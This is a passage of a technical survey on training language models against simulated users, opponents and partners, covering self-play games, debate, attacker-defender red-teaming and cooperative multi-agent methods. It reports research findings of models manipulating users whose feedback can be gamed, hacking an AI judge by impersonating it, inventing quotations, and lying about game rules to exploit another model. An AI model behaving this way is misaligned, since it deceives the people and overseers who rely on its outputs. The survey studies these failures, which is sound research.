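| None (before training) | – | 28.8 | – |
| Prompted to play a user | Separate judge | 39.8 | 5.3 |
| Prompted to play a user | Its own rating | 40.5 | 2.1 |
| Trained on human messages | Separate judge | 40.6 | 5.3 |
| Trained on human messages and estimated ratings | Separate judge | 41.1 | 5.5 |
| Trained on human messages and estimated ratings | Its own rating | 41.4 | 2.5 |

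Every combination raised the score by at least 11 points, and the best and worst differed by only 1.7 points. That difference is too small to rank them with confidence, because the reported variation comes from sampling each assistant's answers three times, not from repeating the training. Gemini 3.1 Pro also estimated the users' ratings in the training data and marked the final test, which may favour the last two rows. The saving in computation is much clearer than any gain in quality.

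The result also leaves it unclear how much human data helps. With a separate judge, a simulator trained only on human messages beat a prompted one by 0.8 points here. Suh and colleagues, who used a larger assistant and different judges, found an advantage of 3.8 to 7.9 points on the same benchmark, depending on the role-player.

The simulators' ratings agree only moderately with people's. On 909 conversations that Dou and colleagues had collected, the trained simulators' ratings had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.40 with the participants' ratings, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted versions of the same models.

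The rating alone doesn't train the policy to interact with the rater, but a simulated user's messages can reveal the rating early. An ordinary judge gives no feedback until the rollout ends, whereas a simulated user who writes "that's not what I asked" reveals that its rating is low while the policy can still raise it. The policy therefore practises reading an evaluator's reactions and responding in ways that raise the rating, either by helping the user or by only making the user feel helped.

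*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) used simulated users' feedback as the reward for training. Some of these users gave feedback that the policy could game, for example because they approved of whatever supported their biases. The results suggest that even if only a very small fraction of users are like this, training can produce manipulation aimed at them in particular. The study treats such feedback as plausible for a minority of people, not as typical.

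To target those users, the policy has to tell from the conversation which kind of user it is facing and act differently with each. The same skill would have raised the score from 0.6 to 0.9 in the two-answer example with mixed partners. So training with simulated users can teach a policy to distinguish between the parties it meets, but here it did so because the reward came from the party being persuaded, whereas a database check would not have rewarded this skill.

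### Serving a user and dealing with a peer

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. In nearly all the training described above, the simulated user is the policy's principal, or a customer whom the principal wants served. The user's goal defines the reward, so what the user says it wants is normally right by definition. In terms of the two-answer example, the user's statements about its own goal have $q$ close to zero. Training therefore pushes the policy towards asking the user what it wants, believing the answer and complying, which is what an assistant should usually do.

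A *peer* is another agent with its own task and often its own principal. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to buy a used camera for at most $500, and the seller's agent would accept anything above $300. When the buyer's agent asks its principal for the limit, it gets a true answer. But if it reveals that limit to the seller's agent just as openly, the price may end up near $500, and its principal pays up to $200 more than necessary. The buyer's agent has to decide what to reveal, how much to trust a claim that another buyer has offered $450, and when to walk away. Ordinary training with simulated users gives it little practice in these decisions, because the simulated user would not exploit its openness.

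The difference remains even when the peer is friendly. Two agents may work toward the same goal on a project, but neither can decide what the project is for. A peer's request may conflict with the principal's, and its report may be wrong even when it isn't meant to mislead. An agent that has learned to treat every incoming message as an instruction or a preference will give a peer's messages too much authority.

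Some simulated users do resist. *LOGIGEN* marks 2,384 of its tasks as adversarial, meaning that the customer holds a false belief or refuses to give way. The policy then has to refuse something that the company's rules forbid, which is useful practice in not simply complying. But the rules specify what to refuse, and the policy can check many of the customer's claims against the database. It seldom has such a record for checking a peer's claims about the peer's other offers or intentions.

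The simulated user in *UserRL*'s persuasion environment is a little closer to being an opponent, since it starts with the opposite opinion and the model being trained is rewarded for changing its mind. But the simulated user isn't rewarded or penalized for the outcome. It would be an opponent if the developer rewarded it for winning the argument.

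## The opponent: a model that competes with the policy

An opponent's reward falls when the policy's rises. In the pure case, called *zero-sum*, the two rewards cancel in every rollout:

$$R_0(\tau) + R_1(\tau) = 0.$$

Some designs instead give one side a reward of $r$ and the other $1-r$. These rewards sum to 1, and subtracting $1/2$ from each makes them zero-sum without changing what either side should do.

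Researchers use the names "self-play" and "adversarial training" for at least four designs. In games with alternating moves, two copies of a model play until one wins. In debate, two copies argue before a judge. In attacker-defender training, one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. In proposer-solver training, one model sets problems for another. The designs differ in whether either side ever responds to what the other has just done.

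### Games with alternating moves

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn poker has only three cards, one for each player and one left over. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade resources that they value differently.

A single model plays both sides, with a prompt that tells it which player it is. On its turn, a player reads the state of the game, reasons in writing and ends with a move. The program passes the move, but not the reasoning, to the other player, which then takes its turn. Neither player receives a reward until the game ends, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. The program then updates the shared weights from both players' turns, using each player's own reward, so the model learns from the opponent's moves as well as responding to them.

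The difficulty is that one seat may be better than the other. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate baseline $b_{G,p}$, a running average of the reward, for each game $G$ and each player $p$:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\,R_p(\tau), \qquad A_{G,p}(\tau) = R_p(\tau) - b_{G,p}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, a result's influence on the baseline halves after about 14 more games of the same kind. The update then adds up both players' turns, where $T_p$ is the set of turns that player $p$ took and $y_t$ is what it wrote:

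$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{p \in \{0,1\}} \sum_{t \in T_p} A_{G,p}(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, p, G)\Big].$$

Suppose the first player wins 80% of games and there are no draws. Its baseline settles near +0.6 and the second player's near −0.6. A win then has an advantage of +0.4 for the first player and +1.6 for the second. Without baselines, either win would count as +1, and training would make most of what the first player wrote more likely, whether it was good or not. A single baseline for both players would not help, because their rewards cancel out and would keep it near zero.

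When Liu and colleagues removed the baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, leaving only its moves, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. They attribute this to noise in the updates. A constant baseline leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates less erratic, and without it the gradients spiked and then fell to almost nothing.

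That explanation is probably right but incomplete. Across the three games, the first player's share of wins rose from 42.7% at the start of training to 62.4% at the end. Even at 62.4%, baselines of about ±0.25 would reduce the average squared advantage by only 6%. Individual games may have been far more lopsided than the average. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. In its training on a similar set of games, separating the players mattered most where one seat earned more than the other, and little in a cooperative card game with a shared reward.

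### What the games improve

The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games won by a stronger model.

| Starting model | Before | After imitating winning games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
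| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The largest gain is 10.5 percentage points. Surprisingly, even tic-tac-toe and poker can produce such gains, but the large ones were all in models that had only been pre-trained. The two models that had already been post-trained gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 46.0, slightly higher than the games did, and playing the games afterwards raised it to 47.9.

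Training seems to work better when the opponent is also learning. In a version with Kuhn poker alone, self-play raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average to 43.4. Training against a frozen Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite left the average at 33.4, slightly below where it started, although by the end the model was winning 62.5% of its games against that opponent. Early on it had lost every game, and a policy that always loses gets the same reward whatever it tries. In self-play, the model won 50% to 52% of its games against a slightly earlier copy throughout training, so it kept getting both wins and losses to learn from.

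Yuan and colleagues saw the same trade-off that Littman found in toy football. When moving first at tic-tac-toe, a model trained on the game against a fixed expert scored 88.0, while one trained by self-play scored 75.3. At Connect Four, which neither had practised, the expert-trained model scored 20.4 and the self-play model scored 30.7.

*SPIRAL* has a follow-up that tries to select for reasoning that carries over to other subjects. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, have GPT-4 score a sample of the games, give the rest the average scores, and change the advantage to

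$$A_{\text{mod}}(\tau) = A_{\text{game}}(\tau)\,\varphi(\tau) + 0.2\,\psi(\tau).$$

Here $\varphi$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the player's reasoning is, and $\psi$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts over the game. In a game that GPT-4 scores, a player who wins by listing cases and calculating expected values keeps the full advantage, while one who wins with a rule of thumb specific to that game keeps little or none of it.

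The model scored 20% on the AIME 2024 competition, up from 10%, and 60% on AMC 2023, compared with 45% for SPIRAL. These tests are small, and the AIME gain is three of 30 problems. The comparison also depends on a rerun of SPIRAL that scored much lower than the original. Liu and colleagues had reported 19.7% and 61.6% on the same competitions, about the same as the new method. The evidence that the extra terms help is therefore weak.

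More importantly here, the scoring can also have the side effect of giving a $\varphi$ near zero to a crude inference about another agent. Feng and colleagues say reasoning deserves such a score when, for example, a player has the lowest card, notes that the opponent's bet usually indicates strength, and folds. One component of $\psi$ rewards adapting to the opponent, but it counts for only a quarter of $\psi$, which has a weight of 0.2.

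### From reasoning scores to conduct

None of these benchmarks measures how a model treats another agent, but *SPIRAL* also includes some games against an outside model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one of them, Truth and Deception, one player knows a fact and tries to mislead the other. The 4-billion-parameter model won 84.0% of these games after self-play training, compared with 49.6% before. The ordinary instruction-tuned version won 75.5% without having practised any of the games. In Simple Negotiation, the ordinary version won 46.2% and the self-play model only 33.2%, although the self-play model had practised that game. Ordinary post-training had prepared the model for negotiation better than several hundred steps of negotiating with itself.

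*MARSHAL* comes closer to measuring conduct. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on games, then put it into two existing systems in which several copies of a model answer questions together. The copies argue for and against an answer in MAD and cooperate in AutoGen. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Working alone | In MAD | In AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Qwen3-4B | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
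| SPIRAL (competitive games) | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe only | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker only | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Mini Hanabi only (cooperative) | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The model trained with SPIRAL gained about 3 points alone but only 1 in each system. The model trained on all three games gained 2 points alone and 3 to 3.5 in the systems, so it may have learned something about working with others as well as how to reason better. Yuan and colleagues also sorted this model's failures by type on a set of hard science questions in MAD. Failures in dealing with other agents fell by 11.5%, mainly because the model less often drifted off the task or ignored what another agent told it. Formatting errors and other basic failures fell by about 7%.

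This is encouraging, but it does not show that competition was the cause, because the model with fewer such failures had also practised Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints and share the score. The table also does not show a clear match between the kind of game and the kind of system, since poker prepared the model for AutoGen just as well as Hanabi did. The other agents in these systems are there to get the right answer, so a test with agents that have their own interests might give different results.

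### Debate before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models that know more than their judge does. Two copies of a model argue for different answers and are rewarded according to the judge's verdict. They hoped that a judge who could not have found a flaw alone could still recognise it when a debater pointed it out.

How much the debaters respond to each other depends on the order of speeches. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model read a short story and defended rival answers to a question about it. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. The debaters wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's. Each then read both openings and wrote one more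 speech.

For training, the program sampled two versions of each speech by one side. Two openings with two follow-ups each give four endings, and an opening's value is the judge's average confidence in that side over its two endings. If the judge gives 0.7 and 0.5 after one opening and 0.4 and 0.2 after the other, their values are 0.6 and 0.3. The method turns this difference into a target probability for preferring the better opening,

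$$\sigma\big(7 \times (0.6 - 0.3)\big) = 0.89,$$

and trains the model towards it.

Debate training made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. The researchers compared debate with three forms of *consultancy*, in which a model argues for an assigned answer and never sees an opponent's speech. Training the consultant to be more persuasive did not make the judge more accurate.

| Arrangement | What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy (%) |
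|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side only | 68 |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two scores averaged | 72 |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, neither having seen the other | 75 |
| Debate | Both sides together, after one chance to reply | 77 |

Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides. The chance to reply accounts for at most the last 2 points, and even those may come from the difference in training, since the consultants had never trained against an opponent. Single-round debates, in which nobody could reply, led to equally accurate verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues found that training nearly doubled the number of quoted words in the debaters' speeches, so it is clearer that training taught them to bring evidence than that it taught them to answer an opponent.

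The protocol also fails one of the four conditions. Before writing again, a debater reads only the opponent's opening, which the opponent wrote without seeing anything the debater had done. The opponent's second speech does respond to the debater, but by then the debater has finished. A third round would let the debater reply to that response.

### Debate training since then

In the main recent result, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The policy solves each problem as the generator, then argues against the solution as the critic. The judge votes eight times on whether the generator's answer is right. If six votes favour the generator, the generator gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

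Without a critic, the policy hacked the judge by writing commentary that impersonated the judge or an opponent. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held. The peak was 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with training on the true answers. Avoiding the later collapse matters more than the modest 2-point gain over the judge alone, because a developer who lacks the true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

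In this version, each side writes once and the generator never reads the critique, so the critic improves the reward but gives the generator no practice in answering criticism. A longer version adds a rebuttal and meets all four conditions for the generator. During training, the program picks one of the three turns at random for each problem, keeps everything before it fixed and samples several versions of that turn. When it picks the rebuttal, all the versions answer the same critique of the same solution, so the comparison mostly reflects how well each one answers it.

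The generator learned to fill its rebuttals with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. When the researchers weakened the judge by cutting its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the generator had misread the problem. With the stronger judge, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because conceding reduced its reward. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer because the critic won almost every debate in early trials by writing at length. They also describe a concurrent experiment with smaller models in which solutions improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

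Rebuttals helped when the judge was weak, and a debate that included a rebuttal nearly made up for the judge's lost reasoning. They made no difference with the stronger judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a similar result without any training. A critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of a debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A developer who wants accurate rewards at low cost therefore has a good reason to leave out the rebuttal, the one turn that would train the policy to answer an opponent.

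Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the critic also needs to learn. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, debates with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone. They also cite an experiment that simulated training by picking the best of many samples, in which improving the critic added little.

Debate training depends on a judge that can follow the argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how debates by Claude Opus 4.5 affected the accuracy of people and weaker models. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. If a judge becomes less accurate after hearing both sides, debate training will reward the wrong speeches.

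Even with a good judge, each debater has to answer the other but has no reason to convince it or learn from it. In the version with a rebuttal, the prompt tells the generator to argue as hard as it can against the critique, whether or not the critique is right. *ReCrit*, by Xu and colleagues, did nearly the opposite by rewarding a model for correcting a wrong answer after a challenge. A model trained only on debate would have practised reading objections closely, but not considering whether an objection might help it.

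### Attackers and defenders

In attacker-defender training, one model writes messages meant to draw out unsafe behaviour and another has to respond well. A judge decides which one succeeded. The two models' rewards are rarely exact opposites, because a defender rewarded only for stopping the attacker could succeed by refusing every request. Developers therefore also need to reward it for helping with ordinary requests.

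Often the defender answers only once, so the rollout consists of an attack, an answer and a verdict. The attacker adapts to the defender's weaknesses over the course of training, but within a rollout the attack is already written and the defender's answer can't change it. The defender learns to recognise hostile messages, much as it would from a regularly updated collection of them. The attacker gets even less practice in interaction, because it finishes before the defender answers.

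If the attacker can read a refusal and try again, all four conditions hold for both sides. The defender then has to notice where a conversation is heading and remember what the attacker has already tried.

Training against attackers also biases the policy. In the two-answer example, a policy whose partner never lied learned to believe everything. A defender that trains mostly with attackers has the opposite problem, with $q$ close to 1, and learns to suspect persistent strangers. To learn when suspicion is justified, it also needs to train with honest partners and have some way to tell them from attackers.

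### Self-play without an exchange

In proposer-solver methods, a model produces its own curriculum. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes coding tasks and then solves them under a different prompt, while a program runs the code to check the answers. These methods usually reward the proposer for tasks that the solver gets right only some of the time, so the two have partly opposed aims. But the solver can't ask what an unclear task means, and the proposer receives only the solver's success rate. Liu and colleagues describe the tasks as single-turn, unlike their own games.

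In SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), the models interact even less. It starts from prompts with answers written by people. The previous version of the model, the "opponent", answers the same prompts, and training makes the new version prefer the human answers to the opponent's, which serve as negative examples. Every probability in the update has the form $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the original prompt, so neither version ever has the other's words in its context.

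The table applies the four conditions to the side that gets the most practice in each design.

| Design | Reads the other's words before acting again | Those words depend on what it did | Using them well changes the reward | Other side has information or aims of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game with alternating moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate: two speeches each, written simultaneously | Yes | No | Yes, but barely in practice | Yes |
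| Debate: solution and critique | No, each side writes once | No | Yes, for the critic | Yes |
| Debate: solution, critique and rebuttal | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the judge heeds the rebuttal | Yes |
| Attack and a single answer | No, the defender answers once | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attack over several turns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proposer and solver | No, the solver answers once | No | Yes | Partly |
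| SPIN | No | No | No | No |

### What a zero-sum opponent cannot teach

A game with alternating moves meets every condition and exercises real skills. A poker player, for example, has to guess hidden cards from an opponent's bets and consider what its own bets reveal. But agents also need some things from each other that cannot come up in a zero-sum game.

In a two-player zero-sum game, if one player gains $x$ because the other believed its message and acted on it, the other loses $x$ and would have done better to ignore the message. As both players learn, messages stop having any effect, whether or not they are true. Promises fail for the same reason. An offer to give up something later in return for a favour now is worth making only if the speaker expects to come out ahead, which means the listener expects to lose. Since there is no bargain that both players should accept, neither gains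 anything from a reputation for keeping its word.

Zero-sum training also gives a policy less reason to find out whom it is facing. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, some strategy guarantees a certain average result against every opponent. In rock, paper, scissors, choosing each option a third of the time averages 0 against anyone. Self-play pushes a policy towards such strategies, but it can also make the policy cycle through strategies without settling on one, so some developers draw opponents from a store of earlier copies. A policy that reached such a strategy would be hard to exploit, which is valuable against an adversary, but it would also play the same way against everyone.

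Shared gains are the largest omission. In the earlier example, a buyer would pay up to \$500 for a camera and the seller would accept anything above \$300. At a price $p$, the buyer gains $500 - p$ and the seller $p - 300$, so any sale creates \$200 of value between them. To make this zero-sum, a developer could reward each side for the difference between its gain and the other's. The buyer's reward is then

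$$(500 - p) - (p - 300) = 800 - 2p.$$

At \$400 this is zero, the same as for no sale, so the buyer has no reason to close the deal. At \$420 it is −40, so a well-trained buyer would refuse a purchase worth \$80 to its principal.

SPIRAL's Simple Negotiation has this problem. The players value the resources differently, so some trades would leave both better off, but their rewards always sum to zero, so no trade can raise both rewards. Rewarding each player for its own gain would remove the problem. At \$400, the buyer and the seller would then each earn 100, and both would do worse if the talks failed. Their interests would partly coincide, so they would no longer be pure opponents.

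## The partner: a model that works or bargains with the policy

When a partner's interests fully match the policy's, all the agents can receive one *shared reward*. The buyer and seller of the camera have *mixed motives*, because both want a sale but at different prices. A model that assigns work to subagents is a separate case, because developers may train only that model.

### Three games with mixed motives

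Mixed motives cause the most difficulty in a *social dilemma*, where each agent has a short-term reason to act selfishly but everyone is worse off if they all do. Piche and colleagues trained language models on three such games, each with two players and ten rounds.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Because the game repeats, a player can punish a defection in the next round. The researchers left out the game's name and called the actions A and B so that the models could not simply recall advice about a famous puzzle.

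In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. An item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. Each player proposes how much to take. If the two proposals add up to more than the quantity $q$ available, the program scales them down, so player $a$ receives

$$q_a = \frac{q\,p_a}{\max(q,\; p_a + p_b)},$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the proposals.

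Trust-and-Split adds messages and private information. The players divide ten coins, and each holds a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, then both submit proposals. The program reveals the hands and proposals after the round, which exposes any lies.

If both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets all ten, worth 100. Each player has the winning hand about half the time, so honest players who do this average 50 a round, while two greedy players average 27.5. But in any single round, the player with the losing hand gains 5 by being greedy, and the other loses 50.

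### Plain training produces greed

GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt. By the second round of a game, however, each game has its own history and therefore its own prompt, and sampling several continuations from every one would cost too much. Piche and colleagues instead play $K$ complete games from the same random seed, so that the players receive the same hands in each. Let $G_t^{i,(k)}$ be player $i$'s discounted reward from round $t$ to the end of game $k$. The advantage is

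$$A_t^{i,(k)} = G_t^{i,(k)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\neq k} G_t^{i,(m)}.$$

If a player earns 30, 50, 40 and 40 in four such games, the advantages are −13.3, +13.3, 0 and 0. The player gets no credit for a lucky deal. The researchers call this method *multi-agent GRPO*. The comparison is still imperfect in later rounds because the games have diverged by then. *MAS-OPD* (2026) makes the same point about applying ordinary GRPO to teams of agents.

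The models played against current copies of themselves, and each player's reward was its own payoff. In all three games, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families ended up at the greedy payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started out more cooperative and became less so during training. In Trust-and-Split, the models told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

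This happens because the update compares games against much the same partner, and against a given partner, taking more usually earns a higher reward. The update does not account for the fact that the partner is also learning and will soon take more too.

In a second experiment, Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against a frozen gpt-oss-120b with its reasoning effort set to low. After about 50 steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, and the gap between them kept widening. The small model sometimes lied about the rules. When it held scissors and gpt-oss-120b held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and gpt-oss-120b should ask for less. The larger model accepted this and used its reasoning for arithmetic instead of considering whether the other player was lying. In a single run, GPT-5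 nano was exploitable in the same way.

Both victims date from 2025 and were using little reasoning, so today's strongest models might well detect the lie. The experiment is more informative about the learner. It practised reading and answering another agent under all four conditions, and it learned to deceive even though its reward made no reference to deception.

### Advantage Alignment

Researchers first developed Advantage Alignment for small networks, and Piche and colleagues adapted it to language models. It replaces player 1's advantage in round $t$ with

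$$C_t^1 = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k} A_k^1.$$

The first term, $A_t^1$, is how much better than expected the round's choices turned out for player 1, and $A_t^2$ is the same quantity for player 2. The sum measures how well player 1 did in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most because $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. When $\beta = 0$, the method reduces to multi-agent GRPO.

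The added term is positive when player 1 has been doing well and now does something that benefits player 2, or has been doing badly and now does something that hurts player 2. The idea is that player 2 will tend to act in its own interest, so it has a reason to treat player 1 well if doing so leads to good treatment in return.

Let $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in round 3 cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for player 1 and +2 for player 2, while defecting has +0.5 and −2. If player 1's advantages in the first two rounds were both +1, the sum is $0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71$. The added term for cooperating is then $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 2 \times 1.71 = 1.54$, and the total is $-0.5 + 1.54 = 1.04$.

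| Player 1's choice in round 3 | Plain advantage | After two good rounds | After two bad rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −0.5 | +1.04 | −2.04 |
| Defect | +0.5 | −1.04 | +2.04 |

Plain training favours defecting regardless of what has happened before. With the extra term, training favours cooperating with a partner that has treated player 1 well and defecting against one that has not, which is roughly the tit-for-tat strategy.

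In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained models cooperated with copies of themselves and with a program that always cooperates. They lost only the first round to a program that always defects. In Split No-Comm, pairs of copies achieved about 86% of the best possible joint result. The table gives average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split. "Summed" means multi-agent GRPO in which each player's reward is the sum of both payoffs.

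| Player 1's training | Player 2's training | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed | Summed | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed | Plain | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Plain | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Models trained on the summed reward are ideal partners for each other, but a greedy partner can easily exploit them. Models trained with Advantage Alignment earn somewhat less together but are harder to exploit. They also take some advantage of partners that always cooperate, so "reciprocal" describes them better than "kind".

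Piche and colleagues then froze a model trained with Advantage Alignment and trained a new model against it with plain multi-agent GRPO. The new model learned to cooperate because cooperating earned the most reward. When the frozen partner was gpt-oss-120b, the same algorithm had produced a model that lied. A developer's choice of training partners can therefore matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

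The method is still unreliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with Olmo 3, a model from another family, ended with the model producing malformed text. The method also requires the other player's rewards during training, though not afterward. A developer has those rewards in a simulated game but would not have them for another company's agent.

### Playing against earlier copies

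In ordinary self-play, the policy always plays with its latest version, and may lose the ability to deal with partners that behave as it once did. Piche and colleagues therefore kept a store of earlier copies and drew the partner from it in half of the games. Each copy took little storage because it was only a small set of added weights. The table shows average rewards over three runs when they removed one part of the method at a time.

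| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Advantage Alignment | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the store | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the same-seed comparison | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the added term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the store, the models became greedy in Split No-Comm, but it made little difference in the other two games. Every run without the added term became greedy, even with a store. Variety among partners apparently helps only if the update also gives the policy an incentive to treat them differently.

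### Training a team on one reward

Summing the rewards is one way to make interests coincide, but most research on training teams of language models gives the whole team a single score. Multi-agent group relative policy optimisation (MAGRPO) directly extends GRPO to teams. According to *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), the agents produce complete joint rollouts, the program scores each team's result, and every agent's update uses the same advantage. *Dr. MAS* (2026) explains that this advantage is calculated as in ordinary GRPO, using the team's reward, and applies to everything that any agent wrote in that rollout.

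Suppose a tester reports what is wrong with a program and a coder repairs it. The team earns 1 if the repaired program works.

| Rollout | Tester's report | Repaired program | Team reward | Advantage for both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Precise | Works | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Precise | Fails | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Vague | Works | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | Vague | Fails | 0 | −1 |

The coder learns to prefer the repairs that worked, but the tester learns nothing about precision, because one precise report gains as much credit as the other loses, and the same is true of the vague reports. The tester's second report may have been excellent, but the coder did not make good use of it.

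More rollouts help, though slowly. *DecArena* (2026), which tests large teams of agents without central control, uses this kind of training with groups of eight rollouts. If four of the eight reports are precise, and a precise report raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, the update favours precise reports in 59% of groups, vague ones in 17%, and neither in the rest.

*Stronger-MAS* (2025) covers both agents that share one set of weights and agents that each have their own. When agents share weights, a single model practises both roles, tester and coder. Otherwise each model learns only its own role, but it trains with a partner that can become quite different from itself.

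A tester that reports once gets little practice in conversation, but models trained with MAPoRL (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) first answer a question independently and then discuss it over several turns. Their reward is a verifier's score of the outcome, plus a bonus for correcting an answer or persuading another model. Each model reads replies to what it wrote and can change its answer, so the discussion meets the first three conditions. The partner's information comes from its own attempt at the question, and the partner has no separate aims. Park and colleagues found that training models individually was not enough to make them collaborate well, which is evidence that models learn something from the exchange itself.

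Theory suggests that team training is most efficient when the agents need to communicate least. Su and Wu compared how many examples one model needs to learn a whole task with how many a team needs. If the subtasks are independent, the hardest one determines how many examples the team needs. If each subtask's reward depends on the earlier subtasks, the difficulties add up and the team's advantage shrinks. A developer who cares only about efficiency will therefore prefer tasks that split into independent subtasks, but those tasks give the agents the least practice with each other.

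### Why a useful message is hard to reward

MAGRPO gives every agent the same signal, so it does not assign credit within the team. In *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead reads the whole episode and explains how each agent helped or hurt. Teams that used these explanations did better than teams using other self-improvement methods in every test the paper reports, including a cooking game that requires close coordination. But the explanations change the agents' written instructions, not their weights.

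A message is harder to credit than an action, because it has no effect until someone uses it. In the two-answer example, the listener's gradient was $\tfrac{1}{2} - q$, where $q$ is the speaker's rate of false replies. If the speaker learns too, its own gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = -f,$$

where $f$ is how often the listener follows the reply.

The listener gains nothing by using the speaker's replies if they are random ($q = \tfrac{1}{2}$), and the speaker gains nothing by being accurate if the listener ignores them ($f = 0$). Agents trained from scratch can get stuck in this state. Language models start far from it, since they already tend to write informative sentences and to treat what they read as true.

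The cleanest way to measure a message's effect is to compare it with counterfactual alternatives. The program keeps everything before the message fixed, substitutes other messages, and has the team finish the task several times with each version. The original message's credit is its average reward minus the average for the substitutes. Motwani and colleagues' tree of drafts, critiques and revisions works on a similar principle. The counterfactual method takes a lot of compute for longer exchanges. With ten messages, four versions of each and four continuations per version, a single rollout requires 160 continuations.

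Such methods are rare in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026. Of its 84 entries, 48 assign a learning signal at an identifiable level: a whole agent in 23, a role in 10, the orchestrator in 8, a turn in 5, and a message in 2. Only one, C3, estimates a message's effect counterfactually. The entries were chosen by hand, so the counts don't measure the whole field. Still, they suggest that most team training rewards a model for taking part in a successful conversation, whether or not it said anything useful.

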